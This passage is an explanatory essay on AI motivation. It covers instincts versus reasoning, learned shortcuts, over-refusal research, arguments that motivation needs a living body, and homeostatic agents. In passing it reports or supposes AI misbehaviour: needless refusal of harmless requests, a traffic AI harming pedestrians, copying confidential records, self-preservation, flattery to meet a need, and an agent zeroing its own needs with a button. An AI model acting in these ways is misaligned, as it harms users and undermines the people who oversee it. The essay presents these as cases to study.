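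A computer in 2001 could already take two billion steps a second. Once such a machine had worked out why hitting back was useful, it could repeat the reasoning almost instantly. Most of its response time would go to controlling its movements or choosing its words. Yudkowsky estimated that replacing the reasoning with an instinct would make the whole response perhaps 0.01% to 1% faster. But the instinct would also make the machine hit back when doing so defeated its purpose, for example in front of a crowd that would turn on any machine that struck a human. A machine that could rewrite itself would judge the change by its existing goals and find that it did more harm than good.

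Although he thought a well-designed AI should never need to retaliate, he used the example to answer people who argue that an AI is bound to develop an independent desire for any useful behaviour. If a behaviour is useful, the AI can recognise that and do it when it helps. The same reasoning applies to things that a program needs. In another of his examples, an AI that controls a city's traffic needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to predict congestion. This gives it a reason to object if someone removes a gigabyte, but it doesn't have to value memory for its own sake or feel attacked.

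How good the bargain is depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the instinct gives the wrong response, *q* the probability that reasoning does, *L* the cost of a mistake and *c* the cost of thinking, including any delay. Reasoning is worth it when

(p − q) × L > c

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the clinic program's deletion rule is wrong in 1 of 200 storage warnings, reasoning is wrong in 1 of 1,000, and each mistake costs $500. Reasoning then saves an average of $2 per warning, so it is the better choice if the computing time costs one cent. But suppose that in 1 of 20 warnings the disk fills before the program finishes reasoning, causing a crash that costs $100. Reasoning now costs an average of $5.01 per warning, more than the $2 it saves, so the rule is better. If mistakes destroy irreplaceable records and cost $5,000 each, reasoning saves $20 per warning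 and is again the better choice.

So the case for an instinct is strongest when a response is urgent and its mistakes do little harm. A sensible designer might combine a reflex that briefly stops the program writing unnecessary files with a planner that uses the time gained to look for a proper solution. Yudkowsky adds that his estimate holds only for a step the machine takes once. In a loop that runs millions of times, the delay can become very noticeable.

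Of the four versions of the clinic program, the one that reasons from the goal of getting patients seen safely and on time has the best chance of handling the records well. It needs space only to save bookings, so it has reason to check what is using the space. If it finds that the old files are the only copies of records doctors will need, it will leave them alone, delete some logs and ask for a bigger disk.

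But it will cope only if it reasons well and its final goals include everything that matters. If they leave out confidentiality, it might copy the records to a free file-sharing site, and thinking harder about how to get patients seen on time would not correct that. Yudkowsky similarly warns that a traffic AI that treats reducing congestion as good in itself might start running over pedestrians to keep traffic moving, because it had never considered that this was bad.

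He therefore didn't want to leave everything to reasoning, and proposed a standing rule against attacking humans "even if it looks like a good idea at the time". Such a rule deliberately ignores context in case the machine's reasoning has gone wrong. Later proposals for protective instincts have a similar aim. Hume's point also still applies, because reasoning can produce subgoals from final goals but can't supply the first final goal, so even an agent with no instincts needs something built in.

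### When training produces the shortcuts

The main objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that it assumes programmers write an AI's goals by hand and every subgoal stays connected to the goal it serves. Nobody builds language models that way. Training adjusts a network until it produces text or actions that score well. Like evolution, it selects for results, even if the network reaches them for the wrong reasons. If a cue goes with the right answer in nearly every training example, responding directly to the cue will score almost as well as careful reasoning. Training can then leave the network with something like an instinct that no designer chose to install.

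His argument about speed is also weaker for these systems. He was comparing a massively parallel brain with a computer that works in long chains of very fast steps. A language model runs on fast chips, but it is more like the brain in that it produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, each doing a huge amount of computation in parallel. Writing out its reasoning lets it work in longer chains, but every extra token takes time and computing power, so a ready-made response can save much more than 1%.

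In one harmless example, OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

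OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had that personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The habit persisted outside the setting where it had been rewarded, and it served no goal that a user or developer had given the model.

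Some shortcuts lead to wrong answers. In February 2026, a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread on social media. Many models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes the mistake to a default learned from millions of ordinary examples in which walking is the sensible way to get somewhere nearby. On this account, the model follows the default and fails to use its knowledge that a car wash needs a car.

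*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. It measured how strongly seven openly available models preferred walking to driving, both to a car wash and to a coffee shop, where either can make sense. If a model fully understood that the car had to be there, its answer for the car wash would not depend on the distance. In all seven models, however, the preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance much as it did for the coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted every answer somewhat towards driving. Six models therefore got the original question wrong, and the seventh got it right mainly because its preference for walking was already weak.

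A correct answer can also come from a shortcut, such as always choosing the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removed the reason for caution. Much like the devaluation test, this removes the reason for an action and checks whether the action changes. Ten models needlessly chose the cautious option in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters. But the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, adjusted its answers to the change slightly better than the raters did. Training therefore doesn't inevitably produce shortcuts, or at least not enough to make a model worse than people on such questions.

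Sometimes a model knows the relevant fact, and even mentions it, but doesn't act on it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 tasks that were impossible for some everyday reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that made the tasks look like calculation exercises. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but did the task anyway in 44%. These figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that caused failures. The more informative result is that models that had gone along with an impossible task often gave the relevant fact when asked about it separately.

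The two teams disagree about how easily this can be fixed. Wu and colleagues closed much of the gap with simple changes to the prompt. Li and colleagues found that a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points on ordinary questions made it no better at telling the paired questions apart. That prompt may only have made the model more cautious in general. A test with only impossible tasks can't easily rule this out, so the paired result is stronger evidence about whether a fix improves reasoning.

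A model that reasons in writing can still take shortcuts, because its reasoning can follow a familiar pattern. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one puzzle about breeding rabbits, the rabbits were permanently infertile, which made the answer trivial. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and solved the famous version instead.

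The researchers also compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, with an ordinary model of the same size. On altered competition problems where the models had registered the new condition, QwQ-32B got 49% right and the ordinary model 59%. The margins of error overlap and both models are now old, so this doesn't show that reasoning generally makes the problem worse. Still, a model that writes a long argument may not have worked out its answer from the facts it was given.

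The closest parallel to Yudkowsky's choice between instinct and logic is how models learn to refuse dangerous requests. Developers show a model many harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, and the model often begins to refuse harmless requests that sound similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this to the way training generalises. Inside the network, requests that merely sound dangerous are very similar to dangerous ones, so each adjustment that makes the model refuse dangerous requests also affects how it treats the harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examined the harmless wording that remains when openly harmful words are removed from training examples. The harmless requests that models refused were closer to this wording inside the network than the ones they accepted. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes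 that existing remedies still do little to explain why this happens in models whose training examples were all correctly labelled.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether it matters if a model learns the response or the reason for it. They trained four small models on 256 safety examples mixed with ordinary instructions. One version of the examples followed each harmful request with a stock refusal and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. Another kept only the explanation. They then gave the models dangerous requests and harmless ones with similar wording, such as how to blow up a balloon.

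The model based on Llama-3.1-8B answered only 40% of the harmless requests after training on refusals and explanations together, but 65% after training on explanations alone. When the explanations named what was wrong with the particular request, it answered 75%. Training on explanations alone made the model slightly less safe. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 2% to 6% on one set and stayed at 2% on another. The explanations may have taught the models to respond to better cues rather than to reason from the explanations when they answered. Even so, the explanations made the learned behaviour considerably more sensitive to context. Developers can put such reasons into the training text, whereas evolution had no way to write the reason for an instinct into the genes.

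## Does motivation require a living body?

Sloman's robot, which plans ways to make a ball roll off a table, has a motive in the broad sense. Many philosophers and biologists would still say it doesn't really want anything, because nothing happens to the robot if the ball stays where it is, whereas a deer dies if it finds no water. In their view, only a system that must keep itself alive can have motives of its own.

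Arguments that motivation requires a living body start from needs, death or feeling. They are easy to mix up because the same writers often use more than one, and because some of the best-known texts are about consciousness and contain little about motivation. A reply to one argument may not apply to the others.

### Needs

Margaret Boden, in *Robot says* (2018), compared AI systems with the hero of a Henry James novella who learns, near the end, that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Nothing matters to an AI system either, she wrote. Boden was a philosopher and cognitive scientist who spent her career using ideas from computing to explain the human mind, so she had no general objection to comparing people with machines. Rhys Taylor (2018), in *AI : lack of goals is a symptom of the problem*, quotes the core of her argument, which amounts to this:

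1. What people care about ultimately rests on their needs.
2. Only living organisms have needs, because only they exist autonomously.
3. A computer program is an artefact, so it has no needs.
4. A program therefore cares about nothing, including the goals it pursues.

Boden took her list of needs from Abraham Maslow, who in 1943 ranked them from food and shelter, through safety, love and esteem, to personal growth. She thought that people's varied purposes ultimately arise from needs, but that not every motive comes directly from the body. In her example, a man queuing for rye bread might be hungry, or he might want to paint the bread, test it for a poisonous fungus or eat fifty loaves to set a record.

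Margaret Boden's conclusion is about caring, which combines motivation with feeling. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her remark that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling". She contrasted AlphaGo, which felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, with Garry Kasparov, who was devastated when he lost at chess to the computer Deep Blue. But she didn't deny that programs pursue goals of some kind. *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), an interview with Boden, quotes her as saying that robots "don't want anything", but she added that they might still solve a problem in ways that don't suit us. So a machine that doesn't care, in her sense, could still work steadily towards a result its owners dislike.

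Taylor, a blogger who usually writes about astronomy, replies that needing something is different from wanting it, since an AI might need something like food and safety without wanting them. A tomato plant needs water, but few people think it wants any. People can also want things they don't need, such as to finish a crossword or to see a foreign football team win.

Boden could answer that the football fan's hope grew out of a need to belong. That may well be true, but it describes how humans came to have such wants. Another kind of agent might get its wants in another way, just as aircraft fly without the muscles birds use.

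Boden could also say that a program's needs are not really its own. A car needs oil, but a seized engine is bad for the driver, not for the car, whereas a drought is bad for the plant. This distinction is reasonable, and in this sense only living things have needs. But the plant has such needs and still wants nothing, so having them is not enough for wanting. Boden would still need a reason to think that wanting is impossible without them.

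Boden also objected that Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who predicted that advanced AI would try to preserve itself, took it for granted that machines can care about their goals. Taylor replies that Boden takes it for granted that they can't. Both complaints seem fair. Present machines might show no sign of caring because software can't care, or because nobody has yet built software that does.

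### Death

In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Inman Harvey (2024) approaches the question from artificial life, a field that studies living things by building systems that behave like them. He divides AI into a computational tradition and a cybernetic one, whose methods are inspired by living things. He credits the cybernetic tradition with making possible deep learning, the method behind today's language models. But he argues that developers have still seen the purpose of AI in the computational way, as making tools for people to use, and that such tools have no motivations of their own. He concludes that if robots ever took over, their human users would be entirely to blame.

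This is a claim about motivation and about how people have built AI so far. It doesn't show that a machine could never have motivations unless one adds that only something that can die has motives of its own. The argument for that premise might be that a motive belongs to an agent only if something is at stake for it, and that nothing is at stake for a program that an operator can restore from a file.

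In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) holds that organisms act on their own behalf because they have to maintain themselves, and that intelligence alone doesn't motivate anything. Hossaini compares a virus, which does nothing outside a cell, with a bacterium, which captures energy, maintains itself and reproduces. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024) similarly describes avoiding death as life's most fundamental goal, which leads organisms to set other goals, such as finding energy and escaping predators.

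Neither work treats the gap between organisms and machines as permanent. Hossaini even proposes engineering standards to stop people building machines that gather energy directly from their surroundings, because he thinks such machines could become dangerous agents without being very intelligent.

Avoiding death is a goal of life only in a loose sense. Natural selection has favoured organisms that behave in ways that keep them alive long enough to reproduce, but a bacterium can swim towards food without representing death. Someone making a sandwich usually wants the sandwich and isn't thinking about survival. Survival helps explain why animals have their motives, but it need not be the goal of those motives.

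Animals also take risks that their own survival doesn't require. Godfrey-Smith (2025) describes in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* how a male funnel-web spider can live for decades in his den, catching prey that comes past. The den meets his bodily needs, but to mate he has to leave it and face whatever is outside. One could reply that reproduction is at stake instead of survival, but then the agent's motives don't come from the threat of its own death.

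An immortal being could have desires without contradiction. In Greek myth, the gods cannot die, yet they often pursue lovers and revenge. Their inventors obviously modelled them on people, but the stories still make sense, which would be odd if wanting something meant having a life to lose.

A related argument, which *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) attributes to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is that things can have meaning for a system itself only if it has bodily needs that motivate it. The paper agrees that the system must have motivation, but denies that keeping itself going is enough. The system must also recognise that things are important and be able to say so. That requirement is too strict, since dinner is important to a dog even though the dog can't say so. And if recognising importance is what counts, it is not obvious why the system needs a body.

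### Life and feeling

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, a view he calls biological naturalism. Part of his case starts from the theory of perception he favours, in which the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. In this theory, a person experiences the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals.

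Some of these predictions are about the inside of the body, and they serve mainly to control it. For example, the brain predicts a healthy temperature, and the body sweats or shivers to make the prediction come true. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad, in a way that seeing a cup does not, partly because they reflect how well the brain is keeping the body alive.

The work of staying alive also goes on inside every cell. Some neurons seem to fire partly to stop harmful by-products of their metabolism from building up, so it is hard to separate their signals from their upkeep. Computers, however, are designed to keep software separate from hardware. Living things also continually produce their own parts and boundaries, a process biologists call autopoiesis. If feeling depends on processes like these, simulating them in software may not produce feeling, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't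 make anything wet.

In a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth concedes that he has no conclusive argument for this view and that most researchers don't share it.

Seth's argument is about consciousness and doesn't easily apply to motivation. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in which he includes planning towards a goal. Because intelligence is mostly a matter of what a system does, he allows that a good enough simulation of it may be the real thing, as is true of playing chess but not of rain. He leaves open whether some forms of intelligence depend on biology.

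His view rules out motives in software only if motivation is more like rain, which a computer can only simulate, than like chess, which a computer can actually play. Theories that define desire by its effects on action make it like chess, because they require neither metabolism nor feeling. Desire is more like rain if it has to involve pleasure.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Seth's article with 50 commentaries, according to his website. In one of them, Godfrey-Smith welcomes biological naturalism but thinks Seth relies too heavily on prediction. Ambitious versions of the prediction theory treat action as a way of making sensory signals less surprising, but a spider could do that by staying in its den. Corals, a more extreme case, release eggs and sperm into the sea, where success depends on timing, but no coral ever finds out whether it succeeded. Godfrey-Smith concludes that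 action is for getting things done, whether or not the animal registers the result. Consciousness might still depend on life, but the need to predict and control the body looks like a poor general explanation of why animals act.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner doubts that the features Seth mentions belong only to living things. Engineers already use similar predictive methods in AI, and some experimental chips work in continuous time, as neurons do. If engineers go on copying such features, a biological naturalist must either accept that some machines count as alive or keep moving the requirement to a feature that nobody has built yet. Kleiner suggests redefining the view as the claim that no single formal description captures what makes organisms conscious. This would exclude designed machines, assuming that engineers need a formal description of whatever they build. But the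 claim would be very hard to confirm, because researchers would have to rule out every possible description.

Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and argues that anyone is very unlikely to set convincing limits on what could be conscious. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises the more basic difficulty that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters.

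Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a language model has "acquired preferences" but no drive of its own. An organism dies if it stops taking in resources, rebuilding itself and getting rid of waste. In his account, evolution has turned this process into an inner drive, guided by mechanisms that reject bad choices before they can kill the organism. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. A language model produces answers but doesn't rebuild itself or secure its power supply, and it gets its goals from its users.

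Heylighen uses the same contrast to argue that language models have no feelings. On his account, feeling something means experiencing a situation as good or bad for one's own life, and a language model has no life for a prompt to affect. A robot body probably wouldn't be enough, because a body of hard, inert material that needs only electricity has little of an organism's vulnerability. He doesn't restrict feeling to biological organisms, but he says nobody can yet build an artificial system that maintains itself with anything like their complexity.

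Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and he accepts that language models have values in this sense. But they lack a drive to maintain themselves. This would mean they also lack motives only if every motive had to come from such a drive, and his account of evolution shows at most that animals' motives come from one.

One of Heylighen's arguments about feeling is also weaker than it looks. He points out that if a chatbot seems upset, the only trace is in the chat history, and deleting the history removes it. But someone with severe amnesia can be in pain and forget it a few minutes later, and the pain was still real. Heylighen could reply that the pain affected the patient's body, whereas the chatbot has none. That may be right, but it relies on the connection between feeling and a body that he is trying to establish.

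### Does motivation require feeling?

Even if only living things can feel, that rules out motives in software only if motivation requires feeling. Anyone who thinks it does faces a dilemma.

If the felt pain of a toothache helps get someone to the dentist, it does so by interrupting other thoughts, discouraging chewing on that side, outweighing the wish to stay at home and lasting until a dentist treats the tooth. An engineer could try to give a clinic's booking program a similar state for when patient records become corrupted. The state would interrupt routine bookings, steer the program away from whatever caused the damage, outweigh most of its other goals and last until the records were repaired. The program would then have much of what pain contributes to action, whether or not it felt pain.

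In 1874, the biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam engine, which the engine produces but which doesn't move the train. If the feeling of pain also has no effect on what happens, then feeling doesn't motivate people, and a lack of feeling can't be what prevents a machine from having motives.

Seth's work suggests that feeling might affect behaviour through processes that nobody can reproduce in silicon. One example, which Seth takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that spreads freely through cell membranes. An artificial replacement for brain cells would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could replace a brain piece by piece without changing how it works. But a machine's motive doesn't have to be an exact copy of a human one. The heart releases hormones as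 well as pumping blood, and an artificial heart that releases none can still keep someone alive. Nobody knows how many of pain's functions a similarly simplified substitute could perform.

Someone who thinks motivation requires feeling can also say that feeling is part of motivation rather than a cause of it. On this view, the clinic program might behave exactly as if it wanted the records back and still want nothing. The dilemma doesn't refute this view, but the view has no consequences for what the program will do, only for whether anything can be good or bad for it.

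Whether an outcome can be good or bad for an agent is still an important question, and Boden's contrast between AlphaGo and Kasparov is most convincing on this point. Losing was bad for Kasparov, and there is no good reason to think it could be bad for AlphaGo. The contrast is much weaker evidence that AlphaGo didn't have the goal of winning.

In a reply to Boden that appears in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, the psychiatrist David Silbersweig thinks that machines might have some meaningful form of subjectivity, although he admits that verifying it would be a problem. Researchers can use behavioural tests such as outcome devaluation to find out what guides a machine's actions without solving that problem.

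### Can a given aim be the agent's own?

Boden had another reason for denying that computers have goals of their own. Boden argued that explaining why a computer follows a goal always leads back to the goals of some human. Heylighen calls such a system "allotelic", meaning that its goals come from others. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* makes a similar point about programs that seek out new experiences. These programs haven't fully made the goal their own, because researchers decided in advance that novelty is good.

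A commenter on Taylor's post replied that no human chose to feel hunger, any more than a heat-seeking missile chose to seek heat. Evolution gave people their first motives. If an aim doesn't count because it came from outside, hunger and the love of one's children don't count either. No one could start with no aims and choose them all, because they would have no basis for choosing.

A designer who builds a program that can die, hoping it will develop its own goals, still decides what those goals will grow out of. Evolution shaped the origins of animals' goals in the same way. If animals' goals are their own despite this, the program's could be too.

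One obvious difference is that designers, unlike evolution, have purposes, so a scheduling program serves its owner's plan while a hungry deer isn't part of anyone's. But if historians discovered that aliens had bred humans to love music for the aliens' entertainment, people might feel insulted, yet it would be strange to conclude that they had never really loved music. So an aim can apparently belong to someone even if another agent put it there for its own purposes.

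How an aim works now seems to matter more than where it came from. Boden's *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993) described two opposed intuitions about autonomy. One, supported by classical AI, is that an agent is less autonomous when its surroundings determine what it does. The other, supported by artificial life and some kinds of robotics, is that an agent following an internal plan made in advance is a mere puppet.

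Boden thought these intuitions could be reconciled. One way is to ask how far an agent can pursue an aim without prompting, weigh it against other aims and revise it as it learns. Suppose a child practises the piano only while a parent watches. The aim is still mostly the parent's. If she keeps playing after she leaves home, and gives up other things to do it, the aim has become hers, even though the parent gave it to her.

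Heylighen's description fits a task in a prompt well, because one user supplies the task and the next replaces it. A general disposition acquired in training, such as a tendency to be helpful, is a better candidate for an aim of the model's own, because it persists across conversations and affects how the model handles each task. Researchers have to test particular models to find out whether such a disposition works as a motive or more like a habit.

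Boden and Harvey both connect machines' lack of motives with human responsibility, but the two issues are separate. A court can hold an owner responsible for a dog's bite even though the dog had a motive for biting. Harvey could therefore be right that people are to blame for what their machines do even if the machines have motives.

### What each side has to defend

Those who think motivation requires a living body can argue for it in two main ways. They can argue that feeling is part of what makes a state a motive, and that only living or self-producing things can feel. Or they can argue that a motive must ultimately serve the agent's own needs, in a sense of "need" that excludes artefacts. If they take the second approach, they have to explain why wanting requires needs, even though a plant can have needs without wanting anything. Showing that animals got their motives through evolution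 isn't enough, because something else might get motives another way.

Those who think motivation doesn't require a living body must defend the premise that a state can be a motive because of how it selects and guides action, even if the system feels nothing and loses nothing when it fails. They must also say how flexible that guidance has to be, because otherwise a thermostat would count as having motives. They will probably have to accept that a chess program has a motive to win, even if it has few or no other motives.

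## Can simulated needs do the work of a body?

An animal's motives change with the state of its body. Someone who has just had lunch walks past the bakery they would have gone into an hour earlier. A chess program pursues a win as strongly in its thousandth game as in its first, because it has no internal quantity that runs low or fills up. Whether or not motivation requires a living body, engineers can give software internal quantities that it must keep replenishing, and see whether it then behaves more like an animal.

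In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the computational neuroscientist Suri suggests that a machine may not need much complexity, or any feeling of motivation, to match its effort to its needs. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but when it is hungry it becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food. Suri doubts that the worm feels motivated in the way people describe.

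### Hull's theory and its modern form

Clark Hull's theory, in which animals learn to do whatever reduces their drives, dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Hull thought that a drive makes an animal active, but that learning determines what it does. For example, a hungry cat that happens to push open the pantry door and finds food will push the door again when it is next hungry.

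Researchers soon found counterexamples to the theory. In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023), Berto, Costa and colleagues point out that the smell of a favourite drink can make someone want it when they aren't thirsty, and that people with anorexia may not want food their bodies badly need. Money is rewarding even though it doesn't directly meet a bodily need. Food injected into a vein reduces an animal's need as much as swallowed food does, but animals don't find it rewarding.

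Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt the theory to deal with several of these problems. They describe the body as a set of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point. Drive is the distance of these quantities from their set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

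reward = drive before − drive after

A reinforcement learning system then learns from this reward as it would from any other.

One of the simplest ways to measure the distance is to square the gap. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20 units. At level 60 the gap is 40, so the drive is 1,600. The meal raises the level to 80, which lowers the drive to 400 and gives a reward of 1,200.

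| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 95 | 115 | 25 | 225 | −200 |

The meal is the same in every row. Eating it rewards the hungry agent, earns the agent at 90 nothing, and penalizes the agent at 95, which would end up further from its set point than it started. The designer therefore needs no separate rule for when to stop eating. The agent at 95 would still accept a snack of 5 units, which earns a reward of 25.

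Squaring the gap also makes the agent averse to risk. At level 60, a guaranteed meal of 20 units earns 1,200. A coin toss between 40 units and nothing provides the same amount of food on average but earns an average of only 800, because each unit earns less as the gap narrows.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula can make several needs compete. In one version, the agent raises each gap to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. With a single need, this gives the same numbers as before. But if the agent at energy level 60 is also 40 units short of water, its reward for the meal is only about 613. A very thirsty agent therefore has less interest in food, much as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals.

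An agent rewarded for becoming less hungry gains nothing by starving itself first. Falling from level 60 to 40 gives a reward of −2,000, and eating enough to return to 60 gives 2,000, so the total is zero if later rewards count in full. If a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 of its size, the agent loses 200 overall. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points, with earlier deviations counting for more.

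Combining drives with reinforcement learning explains the value of money, since learning passes value back from food to whatever leads to it. It also explains why animals prepare for needs they don't yet have. In one experiment, animals received a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early prevented a larger deviation later.

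To explain the injected food, they suggest that the brain estimates the reward from taste, before digestion has changed anything. This estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. For very tasty food, they add a bonus that doesn't depend on need, and their simulated agent then eats past its set point. This describes overeating more than it explains it, since they added the bonus to produce that result. Most of their evidence is from simulations that reproduce known findings, which shows that the theory can account for those findings, but not that brains work this way.

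### Agents with artificial needs

Berto and colleagues gave a simulated robot both a need and a source of pleasure, and tested how it balanced them. The robot moved around a 20-by-20 grid with four charging stations. Its battery held up to 50 units, with a set point of 30, and the robot's life ended when the charge reached zero. It received a penalty that grew as the charge moved away from the set point, twice as fast below it as above. In half of the 12 experiments, each station also gave a fixed amount of pleasure unrelated to how well it charged the battery.

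The effect of pleasure depended on how quickly the robot used energy. When all the stations charged at the same rate, a robot that used 0.1 units a step spent most of its time at the most pleasant one, and its battery stayed further from the set point than without pleasure. A robot that used 3 units a step went to the nearest station, regardless of how pleasant it was. When the stations charged at different rates, the robot that used 0.1 units a step divided its time mainly between the most pleasant station and the one whose slow charging suited it best.

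Starving people also become less fussy about restaurants, but the robot's behaviour follows partly from the numbers its designers chose. The most pleasure any station gave was 4, while a nearly empty battery carried a penalty of almost 30, so pleasure could outweigh a small shortage of energy but not a large one. The robot learned where to go and when, but its designers had already set how much energy a unit of pleasure was worth.

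An agent with several needs perhaps shouldn't add them up. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with three competing needs in a virtual world. They argue that 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation don't make a total need of 16 out of 20. If they did, an animal in a burning building could lower its total by avoiding the flames, and then suffocate. Their agent works out which need is most pressing, given the opportunities around it, and handles the others by routine. It still scores its plans on a single scale, but it calculates the scores from a model that keeps the needs separate.

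Adding up squared gaps only partly avoids this problem. Suppose an agent has two needs, each with a gap of 80, and a gap of 100 is fatal. If one gap shrinks to 60 while the other grows to 100, the simple sum stays at 160, though the agent is now dead. The sum of squares rises, but only from 12,800 to 13,600. A designer would have to make the penalty much steeper near the fatal limit or rule out crossing it.

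Solms and colleagues say their agent has "skin in the game" because a mistake about its needs brings it closer to the end of its simulated life, whereas a language model faces no such consequence for a false statement. They predict that the agent would keep returning to a place where it sensed food but got no nourishment, much as animals return to places where they have received drugs. They haven't reported testing this prediction.

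Grimbly et al. (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, tested a simulated agent with three needs. It grew hungry and thirsty as it foraged, and it began to suffocate whenever it stood on water. Suffocation couldn't kill it but made staying there less attractive. A version that shifted its attention between needs survived all 60 steps in 41% of trials, compared with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 24% for a version that gave every signal equal weight. Shifting attention therefore about doubled the survival rate in this small world. The result doesn't settle whether feeling requires a living body, as Anil Seth suspects.

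Artificial needs don't have to resemble bodily ones. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, propose a chatbot with needs such as competence, less uncertainty and a good relationship with the user. The program would keep each need within a target range instead of maximizing it, so a need to look after people wouldn't make it do so endlessly. A vague request, such as one for a summary of research on sleep and memory, would raise its need to reduce uncertainty, and it would ask what the user wanted before searching. It might offer someone in distress sympathy and then a breathing exercise, while in other conversations it might choose to say nothing.

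Mikeda and Goertzel give worked examples but have not built a complete system. Anyone building one would have to decide how the program should measure its needs. A battery sensor can be faulty, but it is clear what it should measure. It is much less clear what counts as a good relationship. A program that judged the relationship by how pleased the user sounded could meet the need through flattery.

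### Described needs and binding needs

If the needs of Mikeda and Goertzel's chatbot go unmet, the only consequences are the changes its designers have programmed. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that a program has something at stake only if its needs are harder to escape than these. A language model can ignore a sentence saying that its energy is low, or contradict it a moment later, and a new instruction can replace it, whereas a robot with an empty battery stops. Zare cites a 2019 proposal by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio to build robots with vulnerable bodies that the robots would have to regulate. Man and Damasio thought that the states of such a body would matter to the robot in a way that an objective assigned by someone else would not.

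The objection doesn't exclude software. Zare accepts that even a loop made of text would count if it really limited what the system could do next. Many programs have limits like this. A coding agent may have a quota of tool calls, a fixed amount of computing power or a temporary workspace that closes after an hour. If the quota is 50 calls, the fifty-first fails, whatever the agent has written about how many it has left. The clinic program discussed earlier can't save another booking when its disk is full, even if its notes record free space.

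A simulated body can also impose real limits on an agent that acts only inside the simulation. In one of the simulated worlds in Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until another agent feeds it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) suggests other possibilities, such as making a tired agent see less clearly, lose some of its actions or have less computation for its next decision.

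An agent can still need its quota even if an operator can refill it or restart the simulation, just as a patient on a drip still needs water even though a nurse can refill the drip. It matters more whether the agent can change the level of its needs itself. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes a simulated agent with artificial needs to explore, pick things up and open doors, and a button that sets all three needs to zero. Once the agent can press the button, its needs no longer give it a reason to do any of those things.

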